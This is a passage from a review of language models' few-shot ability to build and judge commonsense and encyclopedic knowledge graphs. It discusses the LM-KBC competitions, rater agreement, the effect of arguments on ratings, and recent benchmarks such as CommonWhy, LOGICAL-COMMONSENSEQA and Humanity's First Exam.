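Two recent competitions come closer to that. *LM-KBC 2025* (Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, 2025) gave five teams the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, and six factual relations, such as which countries border a given country. The systems had to return every correct answer, which could be none, one or hundreds, without looking anything up. The best average F1 score was 0.44. The next edition, run by AKBC (2026), a workshop on automatic knowledge base construction, kept the six relations, banned fine-tuning and allowed any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total.

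*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) scored 0.62 in the 2026 competition with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.30 for the organizers' 9-billion-parameter baseline. Its approach, called relation-aware elicitation, gives each relation its own instructions and two fixed examples, one with an answer and one where the right answer is an empty list. For borders, the model goes through the east, west, south and north in turn. For awards, it answers separately for different decades. A second stage turns the text into a clean list.

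The relation-specific instructions mattered a lot. The full system scored 0.65 on the validation set. The score dropped to 0.59 when a single query replaced the separate queries, to 0.57 without the step that checks whether any answer exists, and to 0.43 when the model answered directly without reasoning. Test scores ranged from 0.95 for borders to 0.23 for stadium capacity, where small errors counted as wrong and the model often confused venues with similar names.

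The method uses only two examples per relation, but the instructions contain much more human knowledge than the examples do, including plausible ranges for stadium capacity. The team also had 475 labelled validation questions for comparing models and designs, so Perez and colleagues would call this tuned few-shot learning.

### Can models do the checking too?

A knowledge graph of encyclopedic facts can largely be built from a few examples. Hu and colleagues used a model with web search to check 1,000 of their triples, and it labeled 92.8% as true. A person checked 200 and judged 94.5% true. Because the two samples differed, this shows only that the overall estimates agree, but it suggests that graph builders can leave most of the checking to a model and have people check a small control sample.

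Web search is less helpful for commonsense. *Commonsense on Demand* (2025) points out that the usual ways of checking a model's statements compare them with a trusted text, which seldom exists for commonsense. The study instead used a language model as a judge, with no reference text. Such a judge relies on the same kind of knowledge as the model that wrote the statement, and may share its mistakes.

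A model can still detect some of its own errors. In *GraphMERT* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote a medical graph that scored poorly even when the same model judged it. Qwen3 had often misread a relation because of similar wording, or linked the same two terms by several relations, most of them wrong. Like the zero-shot models of 2019, it was apparently better at judging triples than at writing them.

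However, strict self-checking can reject too many answers. In the 2025 competition, one team had Qwen3 generate candidates, score them, retry the weak ones and pass the rest through a final judge. According to Kalo and colleagues, this system came last, with an average F1 of 0.22. On stadium capacity, it had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of zero. It evidently returned an empty list for most stadiums, which the scoring treats as perfectly precise, and never gave a correct number.

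A judge for a commonsense graph also has to recognize which relation a statement expresses. Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write conversational replies to fit 12 ATOMIC relations. They then asked GPT-4 which relation each reply was meant to express. Its first choice was right 21% to 24% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. Without human ratings, we can't tell how many of the errors came from GPT-4's poor judgment. Some replies may not have expressed the intended relation, and several of the relation definitions overlap so much that people might confuse them too.

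## How far can the scores be trusted, and where do current models stand?

Most of the evidence on few-shot learning comes from human ratings, because overlap metrics reward wording that matches the reference answers, and a model used as a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates. A figure such as T5's 75.7% accept rate therefore depends on what the raters had to decide and how much they agreed.

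### What an accept rate measures

Da and colleagues used the same four-point scale as Hwang and colleagues, and accepted a triple if two or more of its three raters called it true at least sometimes. A triple that all three raters call "always true" therefore counts the same as one that two call "sometimes true" and the third calls nonsense.

The threshold is low. A nail is sometimes in a shoe, so (nail, AtLocation, shoe) could pass, although nobody would look there first.

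Agreement among the raters was moderate. The usual measure is Fleiss's kappa,

κ = (*P* − *P*_e) / (1 − *P*_e),

where *P* is how often two raters agree and *P*_e is how often they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Da and colleagues report 0.49. West and colleagues, who used a similar form with an extra option for "too unfamiliar to judge", report 0.41.

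If 70% of all individual ratings are positive, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and a kappa of 0.49 means that two raters agree on about 79% of the triples. With three raters, roughly a third of the triples would split two to one, and replacing one rater could reverse the verdict on those. Much of this noise averages out over a large test, so a model's accept rate is more reliable than the verdict on any single triple.

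The raters also work fast. West and colleagues estimate that a form of five triples takes at most 30 seconds, or about six seconds per triple. They chose workers who had been accurate in earlier, similar evaluations, which should make the ratings more consistent but perhaps less typical of the public.

Raters can easily accept a answer that is too generic to show whether the model used the prompt. Asked what could stop someone from taking a pet to the vet, T5 wrote "PersonX doesn't have time", and the raters accepted it. That is true, but it applies equally to adopting a cat, learning to sing or almost anything else a person might plan. A model that gave this answer for every HinderedBy head could get a high accept rate without using the head, much as the Gopher models could pick some correct multiple-choice answers without the question.

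One could check for this by randomly moving the tails to other heads and having people rate those triples too. If raters accepted half of the shuffled triples, an accept rate of 75% would be much less impressive. Pointwise mutual information, which Feldman and colleagues used to score triples, would also expose the problem, because it gives a low score to a tail that is probable after every head.

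An accept rate doesn't measure coverage, the share of all the good answers that the model finds. A model that gives only "wall" for a nail scores 100% on that head, and so does a model that lists a wall, a toolbox, a hardware store and a construction site. The longer list would be far more useful for building a graph. Nobody has a complete list of the places where nails may be, so researchers can't measure coverage directly, but they can ask for several tails per head and count how many different ones the raters accept.

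### People disagree about common sense

Raters disagree partly out of haste or carelessness and partly because people hold different views about everyday life. They accepted only 86.8% of the human-written triples in the comparison with GPT-3's graph.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used these differences to define common sense. Its data covers 4,407 short statements, with 697 from ATOMIC, 581 from ConceptNet, and the rest from news, campaign emails, books of aphorisms and people recruited online. Each of 2,046 people, nearly all in the United States, rated 50 statements, so about 23 people rated each statement. They said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

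There is no answer key. A person's consensus score, *C*, is how often their own opinion matches the majority's. Their awareness score, *A*, is how often they correctly predict the majority's opinion. The two combine into a "commonsensicality" score,

*M* = √(*C* × *A*).

For example, 12 of 21 people agreed with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed with it but predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit for consensus and gained credit for awareness.

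The researchers put the same two questions to 35 language models. These are some of the results, in percent:

| | Consensus | Awareness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| Median person | – | – | 79.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 76.8 |
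| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 |

Twenty-five of the 35 models ranked below the median person, and the best one, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of people. Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter T5 model further trained to follow instructions, did better than GPT-5.

GPT-5 predicted the majority's opinion more often than GPT-3.5 did (79.6% against 75.4%) but shared that opinion less often (71.9% against 78.3%), so its lower agreement doesn't mean that it knows less about everyday life. Predicting the majority's opinion is probably the more relevant ability for a model that has to write triples most people will accept. The researchers also told GPT-5 to leave out its reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

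The scores also depend on the choice of statements. Nearly two thirds of the statements were matters of opinion, and some were political, such as whether governments should offer illegal immigrants a path to citizenship. Almost all the models scored higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only facts or statements about the physical world, and people also agreed more about those statements. The ratings for AtLocation should therefore be more dependable than those for xWant or xAttr, which concern what people want and how others see them.

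When Nguyen and colleagues split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' commonsensicality scores for the statements correlated at only 0.60. They also cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of the labels in commonsense benchmarks. Disagreement on this scale makes it hard to argue that there is one right answer. A model can lose points on a commonsense benchmark by giving an answer that many people would defend.

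Three raters are too few to settle the close cases. If 57% of the population accepts a statement, a majority of three randomly chosen people will accept it about 60% of the time (0.57³ + 3 × 0.57² × 0.43). Two studies with three raters each would then disagree on that statement about half the time. If 89% of people accept a statement, such as that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, a majority of three raters will accept it about 97% of the time. Using more raters and reporting the share who accept each triple would show which cases are close.

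### Arguments can change the ratings

People also change their ratings when they read an argument. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took the official answer and one wrong answer for each of 100 questions from Social IQa and CommonsenseQA. GPT-4o then wrote arguments for and against each answer. For a question about where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the official answer is "bedroom", and GPT-4o's argument against it was that people in many households share bedrooms.

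Five people rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) under each condition. The table shows how the average rating differs from the average that other raters gave without any argument.

| Argument shown | Right answers, Social IQa | Right answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, Social IQa | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
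| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Arguments against right answers had the largest effect. On Social IQa, they lowered the average score from about 4.1 to 2.7, not far above the 2.3 that wrong answers got without an argument. GPT-4o only pointed out circumstances in which the answer would fail, without adding evidence about the situation. Commonsense facts are true only in general, so a writer can nearly always find such circumstances.

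People rated a right answer lower when they were given an argument for it. Palta and colleagues suggest that this is because people become suspicious when someone defends the obvious, and take "plausible" to mean "no more than plausible".

The raters in the T5 experiment saw only the triples, so this effect can't have raised the 75.7%. It could affect newer evaluations in which a model explains its answer, because raters may judge the explanation instead. Using a model as the judge doesn't avoid the problem. When OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini rated the same answers, arguments against correct answers lowered their ratings by about 1.7 points, more than they lowered people's ratings.

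### Weaknesses in recent tests

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 found that models still have trouble using everyday knowledge, but some of these tests are much better evidence about common sense itself than others.

Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, tested whether plausibility guides the reading of ambiguous Turkish sentences. In one sentence, the person who ran away from reporters could grammatically be either a fashion model or the model's bodyguard, but the fashion model is more likely to flee reporters. Karakaş wrote 20 sentences in which plausibility favored the noun in the fashion model's position and 20 in which it favored the noun in the bodyguard's position.

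The 86 Turkish speakers chose the noun in the bodyguard's position 26.3% of the time when that reading was less plausible and 65.2% of the time when it was more plausible. For the language models, Karakaş compared the probabilities of two continuations, one for each reading. A small Turkish GPT-2 favored the bodyguard's position in 30% of sentences in both cases. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adapted to Turkish rose from 50% to 60%. Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters fell from 90% to 70%, the wrong direction.

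With 40 sentences, and only 20 for Qwen3, none of these differences between conditions was statistically significant. The people also answered a direct question, unlike the models. Karakaş left out the strongest models for Turkish, so the result is a reason to test them but not evidence that they would fail.

Questions about named people and events were hard even for large commercial models. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 "why" questions that combine everyday reasoning with facts from Wikidata, a public database. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted to make Choi Kyu-hah president of South Korea. An acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched one of the listed explanations.

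| Model | Lesser-known subjects | Well-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9% | 41.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 39.2% | 43.4% |

The general rules behind the questions seem to have been easier for GPT-5.1 to state than to apply. It helped to write them, and two people removed the ones that didn't make sense. One rule was that someone doesn't need a visa to attend an event in a country that lets their fellow citizens in without one for short visits. GPT-5.1 often failed when it had to apply rules of this kind to particular people. Missing facts may explain some of the errors, but the gap between well-known and lesser-known subjects was small, which suggests that obscurity wasn't the main problem.

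The scores may also be too low. Toroghi and colleagues listed an additional explanation only if both annotators had found it, so a model could get no credit for a good explanation that was missing from the list. Overlap metrics were again misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest ROUGE-L and METEOR scores but was correct far less often than o3.

For other languages, the evidence comes mostly from small models. Martínez-Murillo, Lloret and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs exhibit the same commonsense capabilities across languages?*, asked open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to write a sensible sentence containing three given words. The test has 969 sets of words, each in English, Spanish, Dutch and Valencian. The researchers compared each output with a sensible reference sentence and with a fluent but absurd one that used the same words. A model with good common sense should write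 something closer to the sensible sentence.

They conclude that the models did best in English, but the size of the advantage depends on the metric. By one measure of similarity in meaning, the output of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was 0.19 closer to the sensible sentence than to the absurd one in English, compared with 0.09 in Valencian, 0.04 in Dutch and 0.03 in Spanish. By BERTScore, another such measure, the difference was 0.03 in English and between 0.02 and 0.05 in the other languages. A metric can also work better in English, which would make the models look worse in other languages than they are. The human check was small, with 20 sets of words per language. GPT-4o's graphs of daily life are better evidence that larger models also do worse outside English, because native speakers judged fewer assertions correct in local languages than in English.

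### Facts that people rarely write down

Some relations may be harder because text contains little about them. People seldom mention what everyone can see and tend to write about exceptions, a pattern called reporting bias. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that writers rarely mention that penguins are black, while "black sheep" is a common phrase even though most sheep are not black. A model that learns from text alone could get the color of both animals wrong.

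If reporting bias is an obstacle, models trained on pictures as well as text should do better on colors. Cui and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's representation of "There is a penguin" with that of the same sentence plus a color. A plausible color should change the representation less than an implausible one. They ranked 11 colors for each of 521 objects by the size of this change, then measured how well the rankings matched human judgements. The table gives the correlations, multiplied by 100. The last column is for open questions about everyday life, such as where farmers with newly harvested crops would be.

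| Model | Learned from | Parameters used | Object colors | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Text | 355 million | 44.6 | 44.5 |
| Mistral | Text | 7 billion | 58.5 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2 | Text | 7 billion | 59.2 | 46.4 |
| CLIP | Text and images | 124 million | 58.1 | 35.1 |
| EVA-CLIP | Text and images | 695 million | 62.9 | 41.5 |

CLIP nearly matched text models more than 50 times its size on colors, but it was the worst of the five models on everyday questions, where pictures help less. On a second set of tests, the best image-trained model had a clear lead over the text models for colors but almost none for shapes or materials. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, but the models also differ in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pictures.

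The method of questioning also affected the scores. A version of Qwen2 without the extra training for comparing sentences scored 50.3 on object colors when the researchers ranked the colors by sentence probability, and 57.4 when they asked it to rank them in words. Some of the apparent gap in knowledge was therefore a failure to draw out knowledge the model had. Examples can help draw it out, but three triples about the colors of other animals can't supply the color of a penguin if the model didn't learn it in pretraining.

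Negative knowledge, or what things do not do or want, is another likely gap. ATOMIC 2020 has a relation for it, NotDesires, and ConceptNet contains facts such as "a cat doesn't want to get wet." It is also true that a cat doesn't want to file a tax return, but few people would write that, and there are endless statements like it. A negative statement is useful when it contradicts something a person might otherwise expect. An accept rate is an especially poor measure here, because raters should accept nearly any absurd tail as something the cat does not want.

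Models also have trouble with the negation itself, as when BERT completed "Birds cannot" with "fly". The problem has persisted in much newer models. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to write plausible and implausible answers to questions from CommonsenseQA, then used a program to pair them. For the question of where Sammy might go to be among people, "local events and social venues" is right when both places must be plausible. "Local events or empty parks" is right when one is enough, and "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks" is right when both must be implausible. The model being tested chooses among four such pairs. In the mixed condition, the four options use different connecting words. The table gives F1 scores.

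| Model | Help given | And | Or | Neither | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | None | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | None | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Three examples | 85.7 | 77.5 | 10.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | None | 71.9 | 62.2 | 13.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Three examples | 71.3 | 61.3 | 6.1 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Fine-tuning | 93.6 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

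Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right, so the Llama models did much worse than chance on "neither". They were probably choosing the pair with the most plausible places and ignoring the word that reversed the question. Three examples helped the larger model with "and" and "or" but made both models worse at "neither". Fine-tuning on the training set of about 12,000 questions largely fixed the problem, so models can learn the task, but not from a few examples in the input.

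The labels are less reliable for "neither" than for the other conditions. Two people checked half of the test questions and confirmed 73.6% of the "neither" labels and at least 88% of the others. Flan-T5-base, with only 250 million parameters, agreed with 89% of the "neither" labels after fine-tuning, so it may have learned to copy how GPT-4o-mini sorts answers. But faulty labels can't explain why untrained models scored below chance. In a small human test, people got seven out of ten "neither" questions right.

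Gemini 3 Flash scored much higher on "neither" than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 23.5, so newer models may be closing the gap. Junias and Pacheco tested both models only without examples.

### The newest models

Much stronger models have appeared since these tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models in November 2026, none of which were in the earlier tests. Its benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three close variants, for example with different names or a different layout. More than half of the questions include a picture.

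The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People working without calculators or other tools had answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. The questions were biased against models, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. If a model answers question *j* correctly *c_j* times out of six, its score for the family is

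∏ *C*(*c_j*, 4) / *C*(6, 4),

where the product runs over the four questions and *C*(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four runs from *c*. This is the probability that four randomly chosen runs of each question, 16 answers in all, are all correct. The measure is strict. One mistake in a family's 24 answers lowers the score from 1 to *C*(5, 4) / *C*(6, 4) = 5/15, or one third.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time across a family |
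|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The top five models average 85.8% when they have to be right every time. A model's failure on one question did little to predict whether it would fail the other questions in the family, so most of these failures don't seem to come from a missing ability. Someone building a knowledge graph therefore can't assume that a model that answers correctly about a nail will also answer correctly about a screw.

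The benchmark is a weaker test of common sense than its name suggests. Only four of the 136 families test commonsense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On the broader group of 18 reasoning and language families, which includes those four, GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on 88.9%. The errors resembled the trouble with "neither" in 8% of the wrong answers, where the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed.

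More reasoning also made the models more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon's score across families rose from 63.1% at low reasoning effort to 80.5% at high effort. Older tests that required an immediate answer, such as the survey's test of GPT-5, may therefore understate what the models can do.

Kelly and colleagues gave the models no examples, so it is not clear whether examples in the input still help models at this level. On easy questions, examples can add little to a first-try score of 96% to 98%, though they might make the answers more consistent. Examples are more likely to matter for a new relation, where the model has to infer what kind of answer the designer wants. The T5 and GPT-3 experiments measured this, and the most useful next step would be to repeat them with one of the models Kelly and colleagues tested and a relation that no existing graph contains.
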